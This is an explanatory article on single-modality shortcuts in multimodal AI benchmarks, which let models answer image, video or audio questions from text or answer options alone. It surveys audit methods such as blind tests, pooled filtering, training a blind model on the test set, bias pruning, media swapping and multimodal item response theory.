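# Single-modality shortcuts in multimodal benchmarks and the use of hard negatives to block them

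## What a single-modality shortcut is

A multimodal benchmark tests an AI model on questions that combine more than one modality, or kind of input, such as text, images, audio, video or 3D scans. Researchers build these benchmarks to learn whether a model can use several modalities together. Most of the evidence on what can go wrong comes from visual question answering, in which a model reads a question about a photograph and answers it. A model can answer many of these questions correctly from one modality without using the other. This is called a single-modality, or unimodal, shortcut. When a benchmark has many such shortcuts, a high score is weak evidence that the model can interpret images at all.

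### One question taken apart

*Being Negative but Constructively* (Chao, Hu and Sha, 2017) splits a multiple-choice item into an image, a question and a set of candidate answers. It calls the correct answer the target and the wrong answers decoys, which most later work calls distractors or negatives. In one example, the question is "What vehicle is pictured?" and the target is "a train". With four options, the chance level, or the accuracy of random guessing, is 25%.

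The three wrong options almost entirely determine what this item tests. If they are "yesterday", "two" and "under the table", a model can answer from the question and options without the photograph, because only one option is a vehicle. If they are "a bus", "a ferry" and "a helicopter", and the photograph shows none of these, a model can check which option appears in the photograph and never read the question. A model may also need neither the photograph nor the question. If "a train" was often the correct answer in the training questions and "a ferry" never was, a model can pick the train from the options alone. Chao and colleagues found that a small neural network given only the options chose the correct answer to 52.9% of the questions in *Visual7W* (2015). They took the network's design from *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016), whose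 model judges one image-question-answer triplet at a time as right or wrong, which makes it easy to leave out an input.

"Yesterday" and "two" are random negatives, wrong answers drawn from the pool without regard to the item. "A bus" is a hard negative, a wrong answer that resembles the target or fits the rest of the item. A designer who looks for hard negatives can pick one that is actually correct. If "a locomotive" is listed as wrong but the photograph shows one pulling the train, that option is a false negative. The designer can also block the shortcut by asking the same question about a different photograph, such as one of a bus, so that the answer changes. The two versions are called paired items.

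An auditor checks for shortcuts with a blind test, which involves removing or masking one modality, running the model, and comparing its score with chance. A model that receives only the answer options is an option-only baseline.

### Shortcut learning

The broader idea of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). Any trained network implements a decision rule, which maps inputs to answers. Some rules work only on the training data. Others also work on an ordinary test set, which contains new data from the same source, but only a few of these still work when the data change systematically. A shortcut is a rule that works on the ordinary test set but fails on the changed data, whereas the intended solution works on both.

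Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network scores very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the experimenters break the link between shape and position, because it had learned position instead of shape. The ordinary test could not reveal this because shape and position both predicted the correct label on every image. Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. Both the network and the rats did well on a task without using the ability it was meant to measure.

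A unimodal shortcut belongs to this family, but while the 2020 definition requires a shortcut to fail somewhere, a unimodal shortcut may not. A model that answers "yellow" whenever it is asked a banana's color will almost always be right. It is still taking a shortcut, because the designer meant the item to require the picture. Since the term depends on what the designer intended, it does not fit every task with two inputs. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, point out that in some tasks, such as multimodal summarization, the second modality is meant only as a supplement.

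### Biased training and faulty tests

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two easily confused failures. In a training failure, biased data keep a model from learning to use the image. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) gives the standard example. If the answer to "What color is the sky?" is always "blue" in the training data, a network can ignore the photograph with little penalty during training, but it will then answer incorrectly when the sky is grey. In an evaluation failure, the test set contains patterns that let a model score well for the wrong reason, however it was trained. Different data or a different training method can fix a training failure, but whoever builds or audits the benchmark must change its questions to fix an evaluation failure.

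The failures also make each other harder to detect, because a test set full of blue skies will never expose a model that learned to answer "blue". Brown and colleagues showed how large the effect can be. They took LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, and trained it further on 10,000 questions generated by the same rules as VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos. Its accuracy on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it. The advantage from having the video grew by only 1.6 points, so the higher score is weak evidence of better spatial understanding.

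### A short history

The problem dates back to the early neural models for visual question answering. Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015), in *Ask Your Neurons*, reported 19.43% accuracy for their model on questions about indoor scenes and 17.15% for a version without the images; people who guessed without the images got under 8%. In *VQA* (2015), which introduced the best-known dataset, a question-only model reached 50.4% on open-ended questions, against 57.8% with the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, traced part of this to some answers being much more common than others: "tennis" was right for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". They warned that such scores give a false impression of progress, and rebuilt the dataset with paired images. The problem returned with large language models,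 because multimodal models built on them have learned from a great deal of text about the world. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four frontier models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six widely used benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. That ratio includes lucky guesses, but guessing alone would give a much lower one: on a four-option test, a model with 70% accuracy would keep 36% of it.

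### Knowledge shortcuts and statistical shortcuts

Brown and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shortcut that let a model answer without the image. A knowledge shortcut uses facts about the world. In their example, a model asked "How tall is the refrigerator in this image?" can get close to the right answer without measuring anything, because standard refrigerators are about 150 to 180 cm tall. A statistical shortcut uses regularities in the test's own questions and answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have an answer of three or fewer, so a model that always answers "2" does well. In the depth questions of CV-Bench, an image benchmark, "keyboard" is the correct answer every time it comes up.

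A benchmark can resist one of these shortcuts, knowledge or statistical patterns, and still be vulnerable to the other. On MMMU, a benchmark of expert-level questions, using a larger language model raised accuracy more than adding visual input did, which suggests that models were relying on knowledge. On VSI-Bench, a larger language model gained almost nothing without visual input. The benchmark therefore looked sound, but models could still gain the 18.8 points described above from its statistical patterns.

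It is sometimes hard to tell a real-world regularity from an artifact of the dataset. Brown and colleagues imagine a benchmark that asks which of two objects is closer to the desk, and where "the lamp" is correct too often. The pattern could arise because lamps do stand near desks or because of how the rooms were sampled, and the answer key alone is not enough to tell which. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes a similar distinction for image classifiers. Waterbirds tend to appear against water in the real world, while a signature that happens to mark the images of one class is a product of the dataset.

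One correct blind answer does not establish a shortcut of either kind. *CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what it calls the Clever-Hans shortcut, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues. The question asks which colour stands for the television channel ITV4 in a graph, with yellow-green, dark red, teal and purple as options. A Llama model with 90 billion parameters, run without the graph, reasoned that the channel would have a colour distinct from the others and chose teal, which was correct. But the same reasoning fits purple just as well, and a random guess would be right one time in four.

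Repeated runs help distinguish shortcuts from lucky guesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran its 522 tasks three times without the images. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts, which is roughly what random guessing on two-choice questions would give. It did pass one task by combining a clue in the wording with general knowledge. The question asked what recent process had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the model answered with a flash flood or debris flow.

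### Whether knowledge should count as a shortcut

Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as any pattern that makes the visual input redundant in a task designed to measure visual understanding, regardless of where the pattern came from. For example, if a typical height is close enough to be marked correct, a model's score on the refrigerator question cannot show whether it measured the refrigerator or accurately remembered how tall refrigerators usually are.

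Others see this knowledge as part of the skill. Malinowski and colleagues had already interpreted the habits of their language-only model as a form of common sense that people also use. In *Visual7W*, human subjects who did not see the image answered 35.3% of four-option questions correctly, and 43.9% of those that asked "why". Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) make the fullest case for this view in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. They argue that most of what a sentence conveys goes unstated, so any good reader needs defaults, such as that people are happy to receive a gift or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. If dataset builders balance out every such correlation, models never learn the defaults, and if they balance every combination of words, models have nothing left to learn.

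Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear that Schwartz and Stanovsky were writing about training data, mostly for language tasks. A model should know how tall refrigerators usually are, but a test of measurement needs some refrigerators of unusual height. The definition by effect also allows a test to require knowledge. *VQA* was meant to include questions like "What sound does the pictured animal make?", which require common sense that is useless until the model has identified the animal. *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) draws a similar distinction within language. The words "large or small" in a question rightly narrow the answer to two candidates, and a method that removes language bias should keep that context.

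Part of the disagreement is about the word "spurious". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that researchers seldom use the statistical meaning, a correlation without causation. Instead, they ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalizes, whether a human would use it, and whether it does harm. The refrigerator trick is irrelevant if the task is to measure, but it works in other kitchens and people rely on it too, so researchers who use different criteria will keep disagreeing about whether it is spurious. An experiment can answer the narrower question of whether the item needed the picture.

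### Similarity as a number

Hard negatives have to resemble something, and with thousands of items a computer has to judge the resemblance. An encoder model turns a word, a sentence or an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that similar inputs tend to get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Three are enough to show the arithmetic:

- train = (4, 3, 0)
- tram = (3, 4, 0)
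- banana = (0, 3, 4)

The usual measure of embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Each vector here has length √(16 + 9) = 5. For train and tram, the cosine is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96. For train and banana, it is (0 + 9 + 0) / 25 = 0.36. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Length doesn't affect the result, so (8, 6, 0) would have a similarity of exactly 1 with train. The train is the anchor, the item to which the candidates are compared, and the tram ranks well above the banana.

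Chao and colleagues applied this to whole questions. They averaged the vectors that Word2vec, an early word encoder, gives to the words of each question, and took the cosine between the averages. *VQA* avoids scoring answers with Word2vec because it often groups words that a scorer has to distinguish, such as "left" and "right". This grouping is useful for finding distractors, since "right" is an excellent hard negative for "left". But "railway train" would also have a vector very close to that of "train", so the cosine alone cannot distinguish a good distractor from a second correct answer.

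### Combining modalities and comparing them

Some encoders, such as CLIP, place images and text in one shared space. CLIP encodes an image and a caption separately and uses the cosine similarity of their embeddings to measure how well they match. Sim and colleagues note that such models are efficient for retrieval but less suited to fine-grained reasoning, because the network never processes the two inputs together.

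The phrase "cross-modal reasoning" tends to obscure a difference between two kinds of task. In visual question answering, the inputs hold different information that the model has to combine, since the question specifies what to look for and the photograph contains the answer. In other tasks, the inputs hold much the same content in different forms, and the model has to compare them, for example to decide which of four captions fits a photograph or which recording belongs to a video. Retrieval is also a comparison, in which the model uses a query in one modality to find the correct result among candidates in another. Sim and colleagues describe a formal definition that does not separate the two kinds of task. Under it, a model shows true cross-modal interaction when its output cannot be written as a function of the image alone plus a function of the text alone. Answering a question about a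 photograph can meet that condition, but so can taking a plain cosine between a photograph and a caption.

An auditor can test for shortcuts in an item that combines an image with a question by withholding the image, the question, or both. When the task is to match a photograph to four captions, withholding the photograph leaves only the captions, so the option-only baseline covers the whole unimodal risk. That baseline might succeed if, say, a person wrote the true caption and a program wrote the false ones. A matching task with random captions has another weakness that no blind test will catch. If the photograph shows a dog and only one caption mentions a dog, the model can match on that word and ignore the rest of the caption. This is not a unimodal shortcut, because the model uses both modalities, but it compares very little of the caption with the photograph.

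## Testing whether one modality is enough

The easiest way to look for unimodal shortcuts is a zero-shot blind test, which uses an existing model without training it on the benchmark. Other tests pool the results of several models, train a model to find the shortcuts, or give a model two contradictory inputs. These take more work, but they have exposed shortcuts in benchmarks on which an ordinary blind model did no better than guessing.

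### Withholding an input

Auditors disagree about what to put in place of the missing input. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, replaced every frame of a video with a black screen. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, left the audio out instead of replacing it with silence, because silence can itself change a model's answers. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, gave each question an image from a different item. They argue that models react unpredictably to blank images, which are unlike anything they normally receive, whereas a shuffled image is still a real photograph. But shuffling can make the blind score too low, because a random photograph of a bus may push a model towards the answer "a bus".

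The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images using two prompts. They either asked each question as usual, as if the image were there, or told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they tried, including MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Benchmark builders often use the second kind of prompt to find questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some. The ordinary prompt can miss some too, because a model may reply that there is no image and decline to answer, which counts as a wrong answer.

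The choice of blind model can also change the result. A text-only language model can score lower than the multimodal model built on it, even when the multimodal model receives only text. Foo and colleagues found that eight audio models averaged 44.6% without audio on MMAU, a benchmark of questions about speech, sounds and music, while their underlying language models averaged 37.4%. *MathSight* (2025) found a sharper contrast on university-level mathematics problems with figures. Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, did better without the figures than with them, while a language model with the same backbone scored only 24.21%, far below both results. Multimodal training seems to teach models something that helps them answer such questions even without the images or audio, so an auditor who tests only a plain language model will underestimate how well models can do from text alone.

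An auditor can withhold the question instead of the image. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish vision-language benchmark, includes both controls. In the second, the model gets the image and the answer options but not the question. Madaan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 23 benchmarks, using a majority vote of three open models from 2024. On MMBench, the models scored 41 percentage points higher with the correct image and a question from another item than with random inputs. Only four of the 23 benchmarks mostly required both inputs. Two of these, POPE and MME, include questions with opposite answers about the same images. Madaan and colleagues think that builders who worked hard to remove text shortcuts introduced image shortcuts. They repeated the test on several benchmarks with newer models, up to Qwen3-VL from late 2025, and found the same shortcuts.

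### What recent models score blind

The largest audit so far, *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, using up to 300 questions from each. Given only the answer options, Claude Opus 5 scored significantly above chance on 78 benchmarks, by as much as 63 points. Given the questions as well, but still without the video, the better of two models scored up to 71 points above chance.

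Song and colleagues call a benchmark broken when a model with limited access to the input scores within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash with the video. Seventeen benchmarks broke on the answer options alone and another 13 on the question text. Five more broke when the model could also learn from the other questions in the test, bringing the total that broke without any frames to 35. A further 27 broke when the model saw one frame or read captions of the frames. Only 38 passed every test, including one with the frames shuffled. The share that broke without any frames rose from 19% of benchmarks released through 2024 to 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now write or edit many of the questions, leave clues in the text.

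Under this definition, a benchmark can count as broken either because its text helps a model guess the answer or because Gemini scores close to chance even with the video. In the second case, random guessing will score within five points of Gemini. Song and colleagues say that low scores with the video explain many of the cases where the answer options alone broke a benchmark. They don't explain most of the cases where the question text broke one, since Gemini scored far above chance with the video in those.

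Some new benchmarks are much harder to answer without the visual input. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6-astra falls from 53.6% to 6.6% without the images and videos, scoring 2.4% on image questions and 11.7% on video questions. The model has to write its own answer, so it has no options to compare or eliminate. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of expert-level questions, has a blind test that removes the image but keeps the answer options. Gemini-3-Flash drops from 45.15% to 20.43% on it, and GPT-5-Mini from 21.32% to 9.75%.

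### Reading full, blind and chance scores

In *KMMMU*, Gemini-3-Flash loses about 25 points without the image and GPT-5-Mini only about 12, but the losses are similar in relative terms because both models keep roughly 45% of their score. An auditor also needs the chance level to interpret such figures properly.

GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro is a good example. Asadi and colleagues report 76.0% with the images, and 829 correct answers out of 1,730 without them, which is 47.9%. With four options, chance is 25%. Three calculations are possible:

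- The gain from the image is 76.0 − 47.9 = 28.1 points.
- The share of the score that survives is 47.9 / 76.0 = 63%.
- The share of the above-chance score that survives is (47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 45%.

The third figure, unlike the second, leaves out lucky guesses. A fourth calculation roughly estimates how many questions have a shortcut. If the blind model either answers correctly through a shortcut or picks one of the four options at random, the share of questions with a shortcut is (47.9 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 31%. The remaining 17 points of its score come from lucky guesses.

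| Benchmark and model | Chance | Full | Blind | Gain | Blind ÷ full | Above-chance share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 25.0 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0 | 65.9 | 49.2 | 16.7 | 75% | 64% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 20.0 | 68.8 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 47% | 25% |
| MMAU, average of eight audio models | 25.0 | 68.6 | 44.6 | 24.0 | 65% | 45% |
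| MMAR, average of eight audio models | 25.0 | 56.5 | 34.2 | 22.3 | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro, average of eight audio models | 25.9 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 14.0 | 72% | 42% |

The first three rows, from Asadi and colleagues, cover expert questions, medical images and microscopy. The last three, from Foo and colleagues, cover audio. Without the images or audio, models keep similar shares of their full accuracy on MMMU-Pro (63%) and MMAR (61%), but after correcting for chance they keep 45% on MMMU-Pro and only 29% on MMAR. MedXpertQA-MM looks weak by every measure. The blind counts for the image benchmarks imply that the three models compared kept between 47% and 75% of their full accuracy, somewhat less than the 70–80% average that Asadi and colleagues report over six benchmarks and four models.

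When some answers are correct more often than others, always giving the most common one beats random guessing. Brown and colleagues put random guessing on CV-Bench at 33.3% and the most-common-answer strategy at 43.1%. A blind language model scored 40.1%, which is above the first baseline and below the second. Reporting only the random-guessing baseline would make the model appear to use a more sophisticated shortcut than it needed for that score.

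The gain from an input can also differ from the share of questions that require it, because a model may answer some questions correctly only without the input, which offsets some of the gains. On the open-ended questions in MMAU-Pro, the eight models did slightly better without the audio (67.9%) than with it (66.0%). Lee therefore scores each question separately: +1 if a model is correct only with the video, −1 if it is correct only with the black screen, and 0 otherwise. The average equals the score with the video minus the score with the black screen, and the individual values show which questions contribute to that difference. On a 600-question sample of Video-MME, three open models from 2024 gained between 24 and 31 points overall from the video, but only 10.3% of the questions scored +1 for all three. A value of 0 can mean that the model was correct both times or wrong both times.

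### Why a low blind score is only a lower bound

A blind score well above chance is good evidence of shortcuts, but a score near chance is much weaker evidence that there are none, partly because wrong answers based on general knowledge can offset correct ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with four options each. A blind model's general knowledge leads it to the right answer on 20 questions and to a wrong answer on 40. It guesses at random on the remaining 40 and gets 10 right. It scores 30%, only five points above chance, although a fifth of the questions have a shortcut.

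Madaan and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions based on the COCO image collection. Given the right question but the wrong image, models scored 54% on relative-location questions and 4% on counting questions. When both inputs were random, they scored 32% and 22%, respectively. The combined score was close to chance, so the shortcut showed up only when the results were broken down by question type.

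Lee's results on MVBench, another video benchmark, vary just as much. With a black screen in place of the video, accuracy was 86% on questions about scene transitions and 28% on questions about changes of state. Lee attributes the gap to the scene-transition questions naming the transition they ask about. An uneven answer key can't explain it, because the key was more uneven for changes of state. The sample had only about 50 questions of each type, but a 58-point gap is too large to be noise.

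A blind model may also miss a shortcut that another model would use, or one that it could learn by training on a few thousand similar questions.

### Pooling the results of several models

In a pooled test, an item has a shortcut if any model in a group can answer it from one modality. This is stricter than the majority vote that Madaan and colleagues used, which estimates what a typical model can do.

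Asadi and colleagues cleaned three image benchmarks with a procedure they call B-Clean. They deleted every question that at least one of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. No single model had answered more than half of MMMU-Pro correctly without the images, but deleting the questions that any of them got right removed 75.3% of the benchmark, leaving 428 of 1,730 questions.

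Much of that is probably luck. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions with no shortcut, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of them. Real models tend to make the same guesses, so lucky guesses would remove somewhat fewer, but filtering with three models still discards many sound questions. An auditor could keep more of them by running each model several times with the options in a different order and deleting only those that a model consistently gets right.

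Scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter kept only questions on which these same models had guessed wrong, so a model that still relies on its first guess will score below chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned sets only to compare the models used in the cleaning, not to measure absolute performance or rank other models.

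### The audit of composed image retrieval

Luck is a much smaller problem in retrieval, where a model has to find the target among thousands of candidates. In *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) pooled the results of eleven models on composed image retrieval, where the query is a reference image plus a short text that describes a change to it. For example, a photograph of a dress might come with the text "Is shiny and silver with shorter sleeves". The model has to find an image of the changed item in a large gallery, and it is supposed to need both parts of the query to do so.

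All eleven retrievers turn queries and images into embeddings and rank the gallery by cosine similarity. Attimonelli and colleagues ran each query with both the reference image and the text, with the text and a black image, and with the reference image and no text. A retriever solved the query if the target was among its top ten results. A query had a shortcut if at least one retriever solved it with the text alone or the image alone. It required composition if no retriever could do that but at least one solved it with both. If no retriever solved it in any of the three conditions, it was unresolved.

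| Benchmark | Queries | One modality enough | Composition required | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRR | 4,170 | 83.6% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| FashionIQ | 6,003 | 32.2% | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| LaSCo | 30,031 | 38.7% | 6.9% | 54.5% |
| CIRCO | 220 | 74.5% | 24.1% | 1.4% |

CIRR's gallery holds 21,552 images, so a random ranking would put the target in the top ten about once in 2,155 tries. Even 22 random rankings, one for each pairing of a retriever with a part of the query, would solve only about 1% of the queries. Chance therefore explains very little of the 83.6% of queries in which the pooled retrievers found shortcuts. The best single retriever found shortcuts in only 64.4%, because different retrievers solved different queries.

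Most of the shortcuts in CIRR are in the text. One of its edits reads "Show three bottles of soft drink", which describes the target well enough without the reference image. Rzen-Embed, the best retriever on text alone, found 56.7% of the targets from the text and 70.1% from the text and image together. FashionIQ's edits more often compare the target with the reference, and an edit like "shorter sleeves" means little without that reference. This may be why FashionIQ has the fewest shortcuts.

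Queries without a shortcut can still be badly formed. Attimonelli and colleagues had people check 4,741 of them, covering all the remaining queries in CIRR and CIRCO and samples of 2,000 each from FashionIQ and LaSCo. Only 1,689, or 35.6%, were well formed. The most common fault, which accounted for 60–85% of the rejected queries depending on the benchmark, was that the query was so broad that ten or more images fitted it equally well, so a retriever could return a suitable image and get no credit. In other cases, the target didn't match the requested change. These faults were more common among the unresolved queries, which no model could solve. On CIRR, 37.7% of those were well formed, compared with 54.2% of the queries that required composition. An auditor who assumes that unresolved queries are just difficult will therefore keep many faulty ones.

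The cleaned collection is called CIRCUS. Scores fall on it, but not everywhere. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the stronger retrievers, with both parts of the query:

| Benchmark | All queries | Shortcuts removed | Well-formed queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRR | 70.1% | 17.2% | 24.1% |
| FashionIQ | 32.6% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| LaSCo | 13.3% | 2.1% | 13.5% |
| CIRCO | 86.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

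The drop on CIRR is large, and removing bad queries reversed only a small part of it. On LaSCo, the final score is no lower than the original, partly because Attimonelli and colleagues sampled 1,000 queries that required composition and 1,000 unresolved ones, although unresolved queries make up almost nine tenths of the remaining LaSCo queries. By definition, at least one retriever had solved each query in the first group, so the sample was easier than the set it came from. CIRCO's final score is based on only 42 queries.

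The composition gap is better evidence that the cleaning worked. It measures how much a retriever's ranking improves when it has both the image and the text, rather than only the more useful of the two. It equals 1 − max(I, T) / M, where I, T and M are the ranking quality with the image alone, the text alone and both. A gap of 0 means one part alone does as well as both. The average gap rose from 0.137 to 0.361 on CIRR and from 0.069 to 0.209 on LaSCo. Some increase was inevitable, since the cleaning removed every query on which a single part did well. A stronger retriever could still exploit shortcuts in CIRCUS that these eleven did not.

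### Training a blind model on the test set

Every test so far measures what models can already do. Brown and colleagues instead measure what a blind model could learn to do by training it on the benchmark's own questions and answers, a method they call the Test-set Stress-Test.

A model that had seen the answers could memorise them, so they use cross-validation. They divide the test into five equal parts, called folds, and train a language model on the questions, options and answers in four of them, without the images. The model then answers the questions in the fifth. They do this five times with a fresh copy of the model, leaving out a different fold each time, so every question gets an answer from a model that did not train on it. If training improves accuracy, the model must have learned patterns that run through the whole test.

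The procedure also gives each question a bias score, s(x), which is the model's confidence in the correct answer when the question was in the held-out fold. A model can probably answer a high-scoring question without the image.

Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model from 2024. Training raised its blind accuracy from 40.1% to 73.4% on CV-Bench and from 25.0% to 56.4% on VSI-Bench. Both benchmarks use questions generated from templates, which leave strong patterns. The gains were smaller on MMMU (34.9% to 43.5%) and VideoMME (35.3% to 41.7%), where people and language models wrote the questions.

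The VSI-Bench result shows that a zero-shot test can miss a single-modality shortcut. Before training, the model without video scored 25.0%, below the 34.0% from always giving the most frequent answer, so an auditor would have passed the benchmark. After training, the same model answered more than half the questions correctly, still without video.

The trained score matters even if developers never train on test answers, because models can learn many of the same patterns from legitimate data, as LLaVA-Video-7B did from 10,000 questions generated by VSI-Bench's rules. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Training on the test set also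 finds quirks that exist only in that set, and these are less of a threat to honest scores.

The test can also miss subtler patterns that a more powerful model might find, so Brown and colleagues describe its result as a lower bound. They also offer a faster version that replaces the language model with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The auditor has to choose what information to give the forest, such as question length or the objects mentioned. On CV-Bench the forest did slightly better than the language model, at 75.5%, but on VSI-Bench it reached only 43.5%, against the language model's 56.4%. Its advantage is that it shows which clues matter. For VSI-Bench's questions about object size, nearly all of its predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object.

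### Removing the biased questions

Brown and colleagues use each question's bias score to delete the most biased questions in small batches, a procedure they call Iterative Bias Pruning. After each batch, they retrain the blind model on the remaining questions and compute new scores. They stop when no score exceeds a set threshold or when they have deleted as many questions as they are willing to lose.

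The retraining matters because each deletion changes the patterns in the remaining questions. Suppose "2" is the most common answer to the counting questions. If an auditor deletes all the highly biased questions at once, this may remove most of the questions with that answer and make "3" the new best guess. Deleting in smaller batches lets the auditor notice this and stop in time.

Pruning VSI-Bench produced a smaller set, VSI-Bench-Debiased, which Brown and colleagues tested with LLaVA-Video-7B before and after that training. Without the video, the trained model's accuracy fell from 44.7% on the original set to 32.0% on the pruned one. With the video, it fell from 57.1% to 48.7%, so the gain from seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.6 points. Before training, the gain was nearly the same on both sets, at 10.8 and 11.0 points, so pruning mainly helps against models that have had a chance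 to learn the patterns.

Pruning didn't remove all the shortcuts. Training still raised the blind score on the pruned set from 20.3% to 32.0%. Brown and colleagues used the random forest to choose what to delete, but the language model had exploited much more in VSI-Bench than the forest had, so some of the shortcuts it used probably remain.

### Swapping media between samples

A blind test shows that a question can be answered from one modality, but not which modality a model uses when it has both and either would be enough. In a video of a cellist, for example, the picture and the sound both reveal the cello. A model asked what it can hear may answer from the picture, and ordinary accuracy can't distinguish this from answering from the sound.

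Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, create conflicts on purpose. They take two samples that share a question but have different answers, and combine their images and audio in all four possible ways. Suppose the question is "Is there a cello sound?", and the answer is yes for the first sample and no for the second. For each combination, they measure the model's preference for "yes", defined as the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". With made-up numbers, the result might look like this:

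| | First sample's audio (cello) | Second sample's audio (no cello) |
|---|---|---|
| First sample's image (cello) | +3 | +1 |
| Second sample's image (no cello) | −1 | −3 |

Changing the audio lowers the preference by 2 in each row, so the audio effect is 2. Changing the image lowers it by 4 in each column, so the image effect is 4. When the rows or columns differ, Ma and Lin take the average. Their Shortcut Index is the image's share of the total effect, using absolute values, which here is 4 / (2 + 4) = 0.67. The index should be 0 for a question about sound. This imaginary model answers "yes" when the cello is only in the image and "no" when it is only in the audio.

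The real models did almost as badly. On questions about sound, the index was 0.498 for HumanOmniV2, an open model trained to reason about video and audio, and 0.549 for a related model that Ma and Lin had trained. When the image and the audio supported different answers, Ma and Lin's model followed the audio in only 43.1% of its written answers. A model from another family showed the same weakness. Ma and Lin then trained their model on swapped samples, where the correct answer to every question about sound depended on the audio, and the index fell by 59.9% on held-out test questions.

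Removing the image would have been a weaker test than swapping it. A model given no image may well use the audio, but it may still ignore the audio once the image is back. A missing image also doesn't contradict the audio. The swap applies in fewer cases than a blind test, though, because it needs pairs of samples with the same question and different answers, and it has a clear correct answer only when the question is about one modality. The swap measures a tendency of the model, and it shows that the benchmark's original samples could not have detected that tendency, since their images and audio always agreed.

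### Splitting difficulty with item response theory

An auditor with results from many models can estimate how much each question depends on each modality. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues, 2026) does this by adapting item response theory, which examiners use for human tests. The theory gives every test-taker an ability θ and every question a difficulty *b*. The probability of a correct answer is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half.

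Uebayashi and colleagues give each model every question in four formats: with the image and text, with only the image, with only the text, and with neither. They then split the difficulty into parts:

difficulty = base − image part − text part − cross-modal part

The image part of a question's difficulty applies only when the model has the image, the text part only when it has the text, and the cross-modal part only when it has both. Each part measures how much easier the question becomes with that input. The cross-modal part, which they call cross-modal difficulty, therefore measures the extra help a model gets from having both inputs together, and questions with a high value are worth keeping. They split a model's ability in a similar way.

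The extra formats are necessary because two questions can be equally difficult with both inputs but not with text alone. Consider two invented questions, each with a base difficulty of 4. For a question about a famous painter, the text part is 3 and the others are 0. For a question that asks for a number from a table, the cross-modal part is 3 and the others are 0. With both inputs, each question has a difficulty of 1, and a model with an ability of 1 answers each correctly half the time. With only the text, the painter question still has a difficulty of 1, but the table question goes back to 4. If the model's ability stays at 1 and a is 1, its chance of answering the table question correctly falls to about 5%.

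The main version of the method, M3IRT, treats ability and difficulty as lists of separate components, while the simpler M2IRT adds up each list into a single number. Uebayashi and colleagues tried both with 24 vision-language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, on MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench. To test whether the methods could detect bad questions, they swapped images or text between items until half of each benchmark was bad. They then used each method to select a small set of questions and compared the models' ranking on that set with their ranking on the original benchmark. On MMMU, M2IRT reached a rank correlation of 0.9 with 3% of the questions. When they used the two methods to select half of all the questions, 24% of those selected were bad, compared with the 50% expected from random selection.

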